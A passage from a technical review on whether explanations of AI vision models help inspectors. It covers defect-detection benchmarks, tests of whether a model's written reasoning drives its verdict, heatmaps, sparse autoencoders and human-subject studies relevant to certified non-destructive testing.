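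*MMAD* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the most widely used test of such models on defect images. It has 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 images of 38 kinds of product. GPT-4V wrote the questions, and 26 people checked them. With each question, the model also receives an image of a defect-free item. *Inspect Before You Decide* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares newer models on the same questions, and *InspectorGPT* (2026) adds a specialised model.

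| | Sound or defective? | Where is the defect? | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 95.2% | 92.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 68.6% | 55.6% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 83.1% | 67.2% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 70.0% | 62.3% | 75.8% |
| EVAD, Chen and colleagues' system (2026) | 78.9% | 71.6% | 81.4% |
| InspectorGPT (2026) | 73.9% | not given here | 82.4% |

The averages make the models look closer to the experts than they are on the most important questions, because they include naming the product, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.9% and the experts 86.1%. Guessing whether an item is defective would score 50%. Jiang and colleagues score this task by averaging the accuracy on sound items and the accuracy on defective items, so a score of 83.1% could mean missing anywhere from none to 33.8% of the defective items.

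A model that describes defects better does not necessarily detect them better. According to *InspectorGPT*, two models tuned for reasoning, OmniAD and JUDO, described defects better than the model they were based on, JUDO by 20 percentage points. But they correctly recognised defective items less often, at 68.8% for OmniAD and 64.5% for JUDO, compared with 70.5% for the original model. An inspector who judged the models by their descriptions would trust JUDO more than the original and be wrong more often.

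EVAD is designed to improve the evidence behind a judgement. It makes a first judgement, zooms in on suspicious regions, scores each for signs of a defect and signs of normality, and revisits its first judgement. On one of MMAD's four image collections, Chen and colleagues compared this with a version that used only signs of a defect. Adding signs of normality corrected 17 false alarms instead of 8, but it also overturned 5 correct detections instead of 2. Having fewer false alarms is worth the extra missed defects in a packaging factory, but it might not be when inspecting turbine disks.

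The table omits the strongest models of late 2026. *MarrBench* (2026) tests some of them on a broader set of visual tasks, including finding two defects on a circuit board. Gemini 4 Argon and Qwen3.8-Max marked both defects, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol marked the solder bridge but missed the thin trace. One image isn't enough to rank the models, but it shows that some of the best still miss small defects.

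Multiple-choice questions are also easier than real inspection, because the correct answer is already on the list. *RobustMAD* (2026) criticises MMAD for this. A written explanation would have to give a defect's form, location and likely cause correctly. *LDU-Bench* (2026) reports that models shown images from chip manufacturing could not do this reliably, although they could usually tell whether there was a defect.

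Few results exist for safety-critical industrial inspection. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2025), a model with access to a library of reference images and text correctly classified 94.55% of 110 wind-turbine blade images. Its main weakness was structural damage in poor light, where cracks are faint. Dizaji (2026), in *An Integrated Vision-and-Language Pretraining (VLP) and Visual Question Answering (VQA) model*, trained a system to write captions for NDT images and described its accuracy as low. Yao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MMR-AD*, tested general-purpose models on a large new collection of product images and concluded that the models were still far from meeting industrial requirements.

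### Does the verdict follow from the reason?

A language model writes from left to right, so a reason written after the verdict cannot have caused it. A reason written before the verdict may have contributed to it, or the image may have determined the verdict regardless of what the model wrote. *IAD-R1* (2025) gives an example of Claude Sonnet 4 correctly identifying a defective item after flawed reasoning.

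Researchers can test whether a model's stated reason decides its verdict by editing the reason. Suppose a model writes, "There is a second, weaker echo above the weld root, as from the tip of a crack, so the weld is cracked." A researcher changes this to "There is no second echo above the weld root" and lets the model finish the answer. If the model still answers "cracked", the sentence about the echo did not decide the verdict.

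*Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and Mahanta, 2026) ran this test on two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, with questions about X-rays and other scans.

1. The model answers a question and gives its reasoning, for example that the heart appears enlarged.
2. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, changes one clinical detail in the reasoning and works out which answer the edited text implies.
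3. The researchers insert the edited text as if the medical model had just written it, and the model completes the answer.
4. They count how often the new answer is the implied one, leaving out edits that should not change the answer.

They also presented the same edited text as evidence from outside, and as a control they reworded the reasoning without changing any facts.

| | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
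|---|---|---|
| Answer followed the edit, inserted as the model's own text | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Same, for edits to whether something is present | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Same, for edits that swap left and right | 17.2% | 47.4% |
| Answer followed the edit, presented as outside evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Answer changed after mere rewording, inserted as the model's own text | 3.3% | 0.5% |

So the written reasoning usually influenced the answer, but in roughly a quarter of LLaVA-Med's cases and more than a third of MedGemma's, the answer stayed the same. A reader sees only one explanation and can't tell whether it influenced the answer. The left-right figures are imprecise because they come from 29 and 38 cases, but an explanation that names the wrong side of a weld would also be a serious error.

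Bhowal and Mahanta conclude that a model with a high score gives explanations that can support clinical accountability. That goes too far, partly because the edits left the scan unchanged. Any answer that changed to match an edit therefore relied on a statement the model had not derived from the image. In the version with outside evidence, replacing the scan with a grey rectangle raised the share of changed answers only from 55.9% to 68.3% for MedGemma, and from 36.3% to 38.7% for LLaVA-Med. The scan therefore kept fairly few answers from changing. If a model wrongly writes early on that the weld root is clean, that mistake may carry through to the verdict. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often answer questions about medical images less accurately when they reason step by step than when they answer directly, and early mistakes of this kind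 could help explain why.

The other reason is that a model using a shortcut can pass the test. Suppose the lead letter in the corner of a radiograph causes a model to write "there is a crack", and that sentence then produces the verdict "reject". Editing the sentence changes the verdict, so the explanation passes, even though the model wrote it because of the letter. To discover this, someone also has to remove the letter from the image.

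No published study seems to apply this editing test to scans of engine parts, reactor welds or other safety-critical components. The closest evidence from industrial images concerns text that the model did not write. In *MM-SystemOneBias*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a short false description to each image and tested eight models that choose from a fixed list of answers without writing a reason. On MVTec AD, the product photographs used in the wafer audit, the models switched to the false answer in 43% of the cases they had previously got right.

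Across six kinds of task, the models rejected 86% of the false claims when the researchers asked about each one separately, so poor vision was not the main cause of their errors. When the same claims accompanied the task, the models made errors in 26% of cases. Telling them to examine the image first reduced this to 20%. A wrong conclusion made 29% of previously correct answers wrong when it was attributed to a tool, and 13% when it was attributed to an earlier system. If a plant passes a detector's output to a second model for an opinion, the second model may therefore repeat the detector's mistake and appear to confirm it.

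### Keeping the evidence apart from the prose

Some developers no longer rely on the written reason to produce the verdict. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ADClaw*, describe a system that writes and runs short programs to test a suspected defect, such as whether a pin is straight. It stores each measurement with its source and compares it with sound items. It then combines the results into a score:

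$$s = \frac{\sum_e w_e \, q_e \, s_e}{\sum_e w_e \, q_e}$$

Here $s_e$ is the anomaly score from measurement $e$, $q_e$ is the measurement's quality between 0 and 1, and $w_e$ is a fixed weight for the tool. With equal weights, a score of 0.9 at full quality and one of 0.6 at half quality combine to (0.9 + 0.3) / 1.5 = 0.8. The system reports a defect only if the combined score exceeds a threshold and other checks pass, including a check that the measurements agree.

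ADClaw reaches its verdict before it writes the explanation, which cites the stored measurements. The explanation therefore doesn't affect the verdict, but an auditor can check the measurements and arithmetic directly. These are a better basis for a sign-off than a fluent explanation. Some opacity remains because neural networks produce some of the measurements and choose which tests to run, and a defect that no test targets would leave no record.

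Other developers are moving some of the reasoning out of text. *Industrial Anomaly Detection via Defect-Grounded Reasoning in Visual Latent Space* (2026) presents a model, Anomaly-LR, that refines its evidence in hidden image representations instead of relying on text alone. It outperforms other models of similar size, but a reader of its text would see only part of how it reached an answer.

### Attention is not a record of the decision

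If the text is unreliable, the network's internal values might be a better source. Attention, which Attention Rollout turns into heatmaps, seems an obvious candidate. *Deciding Without Pointing* (Lee, 2026) examines attention in Clef-flash, which has a small decision module on top of a large vision-language network and gives a probability for each possible answer.

Clef-flash separated defective from sound items in MVTec AD well, with an AUC of 0.924. Lee measured how often the decision module's attention ranked a defective pixel above a sound one in the same image. It scored 0.391, which is worse than guessing, while a fixed spot in the centre of every image scored 0.760. When Lee hid all the image positions from the module's attention, no verdict changed at the normal threshold, because the large network had already passed on the information the module needed.

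Attention within the large network pointed to the defects much better, scoring 0.863. But it scored lower than the fixed central spot when Lee asked about something other than defects, so it depended on the question as well as the image. To find out what the verdict depended on, Lee replaced parts of each image with the matching parts of a defect-free item. Overall, replacing the defective region affected the verdict more than replacing other regions, although the difference was clear for only six of the 15 products. The verdict hardly used the decision module, so an auditor who displayed that module's attention would have explained little about the verdict.

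### Sparse autoencoders: naming the patterns inside

At each layer, a network represents an image patch as a list of numbers, its activations. A single number often responds to several unrelated patterns, such as scratches and bright edges, so people can't simply label the numbers one by one. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a combination of a few features from a dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the list has numbers. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives the usual objective:

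$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Here $h$ is the original list, $z$ holds the strength of each feature, and $\hat{h}$ is the list rebuilt from those features. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose the activations are (3, 4). The features (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild them exactly with strengths 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7$\beta$. A single feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) also rebuilds them exactly, with strength 5 and a penalty of 5$\beta$. If activations like these are common, training therefore favours a dictionary with one feature for the whole pattern. Someone can look at the patches that activate the feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "glare".

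A feature's name is a guess. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats features as hypotheses that need controlled experiments. The experimenter changes the strength of one feature, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the model and checks whether the output changes in the way the name implies.

De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026) examined the internal features of PatchCore, an industrial anomaly detector, in *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*. PatchCore stores numerical descriptions of image patches from defect-free items and scores a new patch by its distance from the nearest stored one. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the differences between new patches and their nearest stored matches, using a small dictionary of 64 features per product, with at most four active in any patch. GPT-5.6 Sol then used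 examples to label each feature as a sign of an anomaly, a distraction such as glare, or uncertain. On average, it labelled 22 features as anomalies and 41 as distractions.

The researchers then removed or doubled each feature separately, for 43 kinds of product. Removing an "anomaly" feature lowered the scores of defective items more than those of sound ones, and doubling it raised the defective items' scores more. The effects of "distraction" features did not differ significantly between the two groups. Removing one feature, labelled "upside-down (flipped) packet label", cut a defective item's score by 42%. The labels therefore predicted the effects only on average. The difference between defective and sound items came largely from a minority of features with strong effects, and De Santis and colleagues warn that any individual label may be wrong.

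They also used the labels to improve the detector, by removing the distractions and strengthening the anomalies:

| AUC | 40 products, original images | 3 products, changed lighting, position or background |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 0.872 | 0.607 |
| Features chosen by label | 0.886 | 0.660 |
| Features chosen by their scores on sample images | 0.881 | 0.564 |
| Features chosen at random | 0.855 | 0.606 |

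The last column is the best evidence that the labels are meaningful. When conditions changed, choosing features by their past scores made the detector worse, while choosing them by meaning made it better. Even so, 0.660 is a poor result, and the method needs images of defective items, which are scarce for turbine disks. Removing features is also risky, because if a feature labelled "glare" also responds to a rare kind of crack, removing it could make the detector miss that crack.

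Medical researchers have tested other properties of such features. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, recovered up to 87.8% of a model's performance from ten features. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, used a model to name the features of a chest X-ray network and found these features easier to interpret than the network's own numbers. These results show that the features are compact and can be named, but not that changing one would change a diagnosis in the way its name would lead us to expect. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a gap in language models between how easily people can interpret features and how useful those features are for controlling the output.

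No published study seems to have applied sparse autoencoders to ultrasonic, X-ray or eddy-current data from safety-critical parts. The method is promising for developers, who can test a suspicious feature before relying on the model, but it does not yet provide evidence that a qualification body could use.

### Explanations in an engineer's terms

*XEdgeAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2024) uses a vision-language model to put heatmaps into words so that inspection staff who know nothing about machine learning can understand them. These written explanations can't be more faithful to the inspection model than the heatmaps are, and they may hide the heatmaps' faults. For example, "the model rejected the part because of a crack at the weld root" sounds certain even if the heatmap shows only a blurred patch. The language model might also describe the crack in the photograph instead of the area that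 the heatmap highlights.

Translating explanations into text by fixed rules avoids some of these problems. In *Bridging the Gap*, a thesis on monitoring industrial equipment, Amin (2026) converts SHAP values into short texts that name the most influential measurements. For a pump, Amin also plots the result on a pump curve, the diagram engineers use to relate pressure to flow. The same values always give the same text, and anyone can trace a sentence back to a number. The choice of explanation method still matters, because Amin shows that LIME, which relies on random sampling, can give different explanations for the same data point.

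Amin then compares the explanations with the pump affinity laws. If a pump runs 10% faster, its flow should rise by 10%, its pressure by about 21% (the square of the speed) and its power consumption by about 33% (the cube). An explanation that contradicts these laws is suspect, and even a plausible one that agrees with them may not reflect what the model relied on. The method also needs measurements of physical quantities, such as flow or vibration. A weld scan provides only pixels, so someone would first have to extract such quantities from it, as Pyle did for pipeline cracks.

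## Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

Even a faithful explanation in plain language is of little use to an inspector if it doesn't change their decisions. To measure its effect, researchers randomly assign people to two groups, give both groups the same images and model outputs, and show the explanation to only one. Comparing people who had an explained model with people who had no model would mix the effect of the explanation with the effect of the model's output.

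Overall accuracy can still mislead. For a decision with two possible answers,

$$\text{accuracy} = r f + (1 - r)\, o$$

where $r$ is the share of cases in which the model is right, $f$ is how often people follow it in those cases, and $o$ is how often they overrule it when it is wrong. If the model is right 95% of the time, $f$ counts 19 times as much as $o$. An explanation that merely made people more obedient would therefore raise accuracy, although they would catch fewer mistakes. Researchers need to score the two kinds of case separately to notice this. The study *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, included only cases in which the advice was correct, so it can't show what the explanations do when the advice is wrong.

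Over-reliance means accepting a system's output without the checks that would have exposed its error. The rate at which people accept wrong outputs is only a rough measure of this, because someone may check carefully and still make the same mistake as the model. Researchers can measure over-reliance better by also recording what people checked, such as which data they opened or where they looked, and how often people make the same mistake without a model.

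### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The most favourable evidence from industry comes from a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers there to inspect images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing or wrong component. The workers had 35 minutes, or about 10 seconds per board, and a picture of a faultless board for comparison. A model gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could make mistakes. One group also saw a heatmap of where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

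The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. They left out six workers who ran out of time and two who approved every board. The remaining 48 had nearly 14 years of experience on average and made 9,600 assessments. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists each assessed whether the same 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion, making 5,650 assessments in total. Seven of the images showed a lesion, and again only one group had heatmaps.

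| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In the factory, workers who saw the heatmap missed 7% of the defects, compared with 18% for those who saw only the model's score. They worked just as fast and caught more of the model's mistakes. Much of the gain came from no longer disregarding an accurate model. The model alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, so the workers who saw only its score would have done better by following its predictions. Of the workers with heatmaps, 73.1% did better than the model alone.

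There is less evidence about the model's mistakes than one would expect from 9,600 assessments. The published rates imply that the model was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, with two missed defects and three false calls, and every worker saw the same five. If the heatmap happened to highlight the two missed defects, that alone could explain why workers found them. This kind of heatmap could well do so, since it may show a bright spot at a defect even if the board's overall score stays above 90. Different missed defects might have given a different result.

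The radiologists' results are less encouraging. With heatmaps, their balanced accuracy rose because they reported lesions in fewer of the healthy images, about 23% instead of 32%. They did not find more lesions, and they overruled the model less often when it was wrong. The published rates again imply five wrong outputs, here out of 50, so $r$ is 0.9. By the formula, following correct outputs more often added 8.7 percentage points to ordinary accuracy, and overruling wrong ones less often subtracted 0.7.

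Senoner and colleagues attribute the benefit of heatmaps to experts following correct outputs more often and overruling wrong ones more often. Only the factory experiment supports the claim about wrong outputs. With heatmaps, the share of wrong outputs that radiologists overruled fell from 57.7% to 50.8%. There were so few wrong outputs that this drop may be due to chance, but it isn't evidence that heatmaps helped radiologists catch mistakes.

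The radiologists caught many of the model's misses without help from heatmaps. The model found five of the seven lesions, and the radiologists in both groups averaged 6.3. Even if they found all five that the model found, they must also have found about two thirds of the ones it missed. They could do this because they examined every image, which an analyst doesn't do when a model screens the data.

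### When the highlight is in the wrong place

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports two experiments that used a simulated model, because a working model makes too few mistakes for researchers to study each kind separately. Each experiment had 30 volunteers, mostly students, who looked for faulty bars in pictures of a chocolate mould. Each mould held 81 bars and had at most one fault. Before each picture, a message stated whether the model had classified the chocolate as faulty. In half of the session, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the model reported one. The volunteers had five seconds to decide.

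The table gives the share of wrong decisions in the second experiment, which used only fine fractures, the hardest type of fault.

| Situation | Share of pictures | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports a fault, box is on it | 47% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Model reports a fault, box is elsewhere | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Model misses a fault, no box | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
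| Model correctly reports no fault, no box | 23% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Model reports a fault where there is none | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. The first experiment, which included easier faults, showed the same pattern with smaller effects. In that experiment, a misplaced box raised errors from 17.2% to 27.4%.

When the boxes were misplaced, the model's verdict was correct and only its explanation was wrong. In the second experiment, eye tracking showed that the volunteers spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould after a misplaced box, compared with 2.6 seconds when there were no boxes. They looked at the actual fault in 53.6% of the pictures with misplaced boxes, compared with 74.9% of those without boxes. Many evidently checked the box, found intact chocolate and concluded that the model had raised a false alarm.

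Industrial operators may make the same inference. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the EU-funded EXPLAIN project, warns that operators often don't distinguish a model from its explanation, although developers do. An unfaithful heatmap can therefore do harm even when the model is right. On the wafer maps described earlier, Grad-CAM highlighted nearly the same corner for every defect. An inspector who kept checking that corner and finding nothing might start to reject correct alerts.

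Still, the boxes helped overall. When the first three rows are weighted by how often they occurred, the volunteers missed about 34 of every 100 faults without boxes and 17 with them. But with boxes, more than 90% of the missed faults were ones that the model had also missed or that had a box in the wrong place, compared with about a third without boxes. The volunteers' errors had become much more dependent on the system's errors, which makes a human check less valuable because it helps most when the person notices what the model does not.

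When the model missed a fault, there was no box, so the explanation did nothing to reveal the fault and the pictures looked the same in both halves of the session. Volunteers looked at the fault about equally often, in 68.4% of pictures with the box system and 68.9% without it. The rise in errors from 43.1% to 50.9% was not significant, though an experiment with 30 people could easily fail to detect a moderate effect.

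Müller and colleagues saw little over-reliance, since the volunteers checked the boxes and rarely accepted a false alarm. They also point out that judging whether people check too little requires first defining how much checking would be best. Finding one bad bar among several hundred may not be worth much effort. A missed crack in a turbine disk is far more serious, so an inspector who cut the search short in the same way would be relying too much on the system.

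### A biased model and its visible bias

The chocolate experiments included random errors, but a model that has learned a shortcut makes systematic ones. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations expose such a model. It asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to judge from patients' symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused their breathing failure. Each clinician assessed two cases without a model and then up to six with one. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also received image-based explanations.

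Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Change from this baseline, in percentage points | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations reduced the accuracy loss from the biased model by about 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The data are therefore compatible with a useful improvement or slight additional harm. Even an improvement of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points below their accuracy without a model.

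The heatmaps did show the bias. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Even a faithful explanation doesn't protect against a model's mistakes if the person reading it fails to draw the right conclusion. In the weld example, a heatmap could correctly highlight the lead letter and the inspector could still trust the model.

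Developers seem to do better at this. The students who saw heatmaps of wolves and huskies noticed the snow, but they had ten results to compare and knew their task was to assess the classifier. The clinicians had three biased predictions each and were asked to diagnose a patient, so they may have had neither enough examples nor a reason to look for a pattern.

### What 68 studies have in common

This difference between assessing a model and assessing an image also appears in a much larger body of research. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 experiments and other user studies of heatmaps and similar highlighting. Of the 47 studies that included a comparison without explanations, 55.3% found a benefit, 70.2% found no effect and 29.8% found a cost, with some studies reporting more than one of these results.

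The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can find a benefit under one condition and a drawback under another. They therefore don't show how likely a heatmap is to help. The quality of the evidence also varies. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of performance, and only 8.8% used experts in the field the images came from.

The effect depended on the task. When people had to judge the model, for instance by looking for a bias, heatmaps mostly helped if the model was wrong. When they had to judge the image, heatmaps helped only if the model was right. This makes sense because a highlight on an irrelevant area exposes a fault to someone checking the model but misdirects someone looking for a crack. Inspectors judge images, so this pattern suggests that heatmaps will help them only when the model is right. The Siemens workers are an exception,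 for reasons that may not apply to other inspections.

In a 2019 study by Sayres and colleagues, which Müller discusses, heatmaps made physicians' diagnoses more accurate when the disease was present but led them to find disease in healthy images. More convincing highlights may not solve this problem, since in an experiment by Maehigashi and colleagues, well-placed highlights led people to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong.

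Heatmaps were also little help when a model confused two classes that look alike, such as two species of fox, because the highlights were nearly the same for right and wrong answers. Ultrasonic inspection has a similar difficulty, because a crack at the weld root and the shape of the root itself can produce echoes from almost the same place. A heatmap would highlight that place in both cases, and the inspector would still have to decide what caused the echo.

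A newer review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), covers 51 studies, all of clinicians. It concluded that heatmaps improved clinicians' opinions of a model more clearly than their decisions. In one experiment, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model and 88.5% with a model and a heatmap. The heatmap did not significantly improve on the model alone. Explanations based on examples or medical concepts were associated with better decisions in several studies. That is mildly encouraging for prototype networks, but the reviewers call this research "methodologically fragile". They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

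### Why the results differ

The Siemens workers caught more of the model's mistakes with heatmaps, and the other groups did not. Their working conditions differed in several ways.

| | Circuit boards | Chest X-rays | Chocolate, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items with a defect | 14% | 14% | 67% |
| Items on which the model was wrong | 2.5% | 10% | 20% |
| Time allowed per item | about 10 seconds | about 42 seconds | 5 seconds |
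| Model's misses and false calls caught, without explanation | 86.4% | 57.7% | 57% of misses, 91% of false calls |
| The same, with explanation | 96.9% | 50.8% | 49% of misses, 93% of false calls |

Expertise doesn't account for much of the difference here. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with untrained people recruited online, the heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 points among the workers. The radiologists were highly trained and benefited less. In mammography research by Alberdi and colleagues (2008), computer-generated marks helped weaker readers but even made the best ones worse.

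It probably matters more whether a person can check the highlight by eye. On a circuit board, even an untrained worker can compare the highlighted spot with the reference picture and see whether a component is missing. A faint shadow on an X-ray has no such reference, so looking at the highlighted area again may not settle whether it is a lesion. In the chocolate experiments, people handled false alarms well because they could easily see that a box was empty, but this gave them no information about the other 80 bars.

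Time pressure alone can't explain the results, since the radiologists had four times as long per image as the factory workers and caught fewer mistakes. But it may have made the misplaced boxes more harmful, because a volunteer with five seconds to check 81 bars can't search the rest properly after spending a second or two on an empty box. Müller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people checked automated systems less when they were busy or when checking was complicated.

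How often a model is wrong affects what people learn about it during an experiment. Someone who works with a system that is wrong or badly explained in 30% of cases, as in the chocolate task, soon has reason to check it. Earlier research on visual cues suggests that people rely more on cues that are more reliable, and then make more mistakes on the rare occasions when those cues are wrong. People could therefore over-rely on a highly accurate inspection model more than on the systems in these experiments.

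### How far this applies to certified inspection

Defects are much rarer in practice than in any of these experiments. About one in seven of the images shown to Siemens workers had a defective board, whereas about one in 325 of the used powdered-metal disks described at the beginning had a crack. The Siemens model missed 2 of 28 defects and raised false alarms on 3 of 172 sound boards, so 26 of its 29 alerts, or about 90%, were real. A model with the same error rates inspecting 325 disks would raise between five and six false alarms and catch at most one real crack, so only about one alert in seven would be real.

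An analyst who works with this model would therefore learn that most highlights are harmless. They would also learn to trust the model when it reports nothing, because it would miss a crack only once in about 4,550 disks. Both lessons would be correct, but they would make it harder to notice when a highlight marks a real crack or when the model has missed one. Experiments in which one in seven items is defective can't show how well an explanation counteracts habits formed over thousands of sound parts.

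Ultrasonic signals are also harder to interpret than pictures of circuit boards. The closest comparison in Müller's review is probably an experiment by Richard and colleagues (2023) with sonar images, which are also made from reflected sound. In that experiment, heatmaps did not help experts classify underwater mines more accurately. An ultrasonic analyst can also use other information, such as the part's drawing, scans from other angles and the original signal. This might make a highlighted area easier to check, but that needs testing.

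The experiments were also short. The factory and X-ray tasks took at most 35 minutes, and a session in the first chocolate experiment took about an hour, whereas inspectors in nuclear plants have to concentrate for long periods amid distractions, according to EPRI. Fatigue could make highlights more useful, because they draw attention to things a tired analyst might overlook. It could equally make the analyst less willing to search anywhere else.

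One experiment did use an NDT task, though it did not test explanations. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) had people evaluate inspection data with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes, and recorded their agreement with it and how often they verified its results. They accepted some of its errors and rejected some of its correct information, which made their defect sizing less reliable. Bertović attributes the accepted errors partly to a lack of verification and the rejected information to a possible misunderstanding of the task. Telling participants that the aid was highly reliable did not change how they perceived its performance, so a warning about its reliability might not change much either.

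People did not show the same weakness towards human colleagues. In another experiment in the same thesis, participants who expected someone else to repeat their work tried just as hard as those working alone, and those who checked the work of a supposedly more experienced predecessor performed better. Bertović had expected the opposite in both cases and says the method's limitations may be one reason. If the result holds, experience with two human readers is a poor guide to how an inspector will treat a model.

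None of the experiments with explanations described here included certified NDT inspectors, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have filled this gap. Recent work in the field addresses related questions. *Human machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis* (Tunukovic, 2025) examines ways for people and machines to share the interpretation of ultrasonic data, which is still mostly manual. In the conference talk *Human Factors in Non Destructive Testing*, Bertovic (2025) listed trust, the division of tasks, responsibility and the loss of skills among the main challenges AI poses for inspectors.

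A convincing experiment would randomly assign certified inspectors to work with or without explanations on the kind of data they normally analyse. It would need to include cracks that the model misses while highlighting the wrong place, and to record which areas the inspectors open. Natural errors would be too rare to wait for if the model misses one crack in 4,550 disks, so the researchers would have to add flaws to the data. They could keep these flaws rare by mixing a few into several weeks of ordinary work, provided that the plant kept them out of the records of real parts.

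## Can testing and monitoring stand in for explanation?

Explanations have a mixed record of helping people catch a model's mistakes. A plant might do better to test its model thoroughly and monitor it closely in use, without trying to explain its outputs. Some writers on medical AI recommend this, and nuclear inspection already has a similar procedure.

### The argument from medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors can justifiably use a system nobody can explain if careful trials have shown it to be accurate. Medicine has long worked this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

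Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible in breast cancer on the theory that this would stop the disease from returning, until clinical trials refuted it. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many had expected to protect them. More of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. London concludes that where theories fail this often, test results deserve more trust than explanations, and that preferring a less accurate model because people can understand it may lead to deaths.

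London asks developers not only to get a good score on held-back images but also to test the model on several datasets, find the conditions under which it fails, and compare it with current practice in trials that measure patient outcomes. Doctors should then use it only for the task the trials covered, and someone should keep checking its accuracy. Few developers do all this. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) report that fewer than 4% of machine-learning studies in high-impact medical informatics journals validate the model on outside data, and even fewer quantify its uncertainty.

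Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) similarly recommended rigorous validation over explanations of single cases. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises their reason: a doctor often can't tell whether the explanation of one result is sensible and falls back on intuition. Explanations may still be useful for studying how a model behaves in general.

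Cinà and colleagues reply that this problem mostly concerns images. A pixel means nothing on its own, so when a heatmap highlights a kidney, the doctor doesn't know whether the model recognised a kidney or something else in the same place. If the doctor is told instead that the model relied on the patient's blood sugar, he or she can judge whether that makes sense. Most inspection data are images or signals, so the problem fully applies to them. Pyle's crack-sizing network, which works from 28 measured numbers, is closer to the blood-sugar case.

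London's argument applies only partly to inspection because it depends on how little medicine knows about causes. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts can calculate why a bridge will stand. Inspection is somewhere in between. Physics predicts fairly well how sound reflects from a flat crack, but no formula describes how an experienced analyst distinguishes a faint crack from grain noise. An engineer who replaces a physical criterion with an opaque model therefore loses a causal explanation of the kind that medicine often lacks.

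One medical case is awkward for both sides. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. In the records, they did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the scores to decide who needed intensive care would have given these patients low priority. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network's predictions were right, and that the mistake would be to use them for a decision nobody had tested them on.

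Something similar could happen with engine parts if a model learns from maintenance records which parts fail in service. Parts with known cracks may fail less often than others because workshops replace them early, so the model could treat a crack as a sign of low risk. Testing the model on the decision it will support would reveal this error, but someone first has to notice that this decision differs from the one in the records. A readable model makes that difference easier to notice.

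### How ENIQ would qualify a model

ENIQ's guidance on machine learning relies heavily on testing, but it also asks for a written argument.

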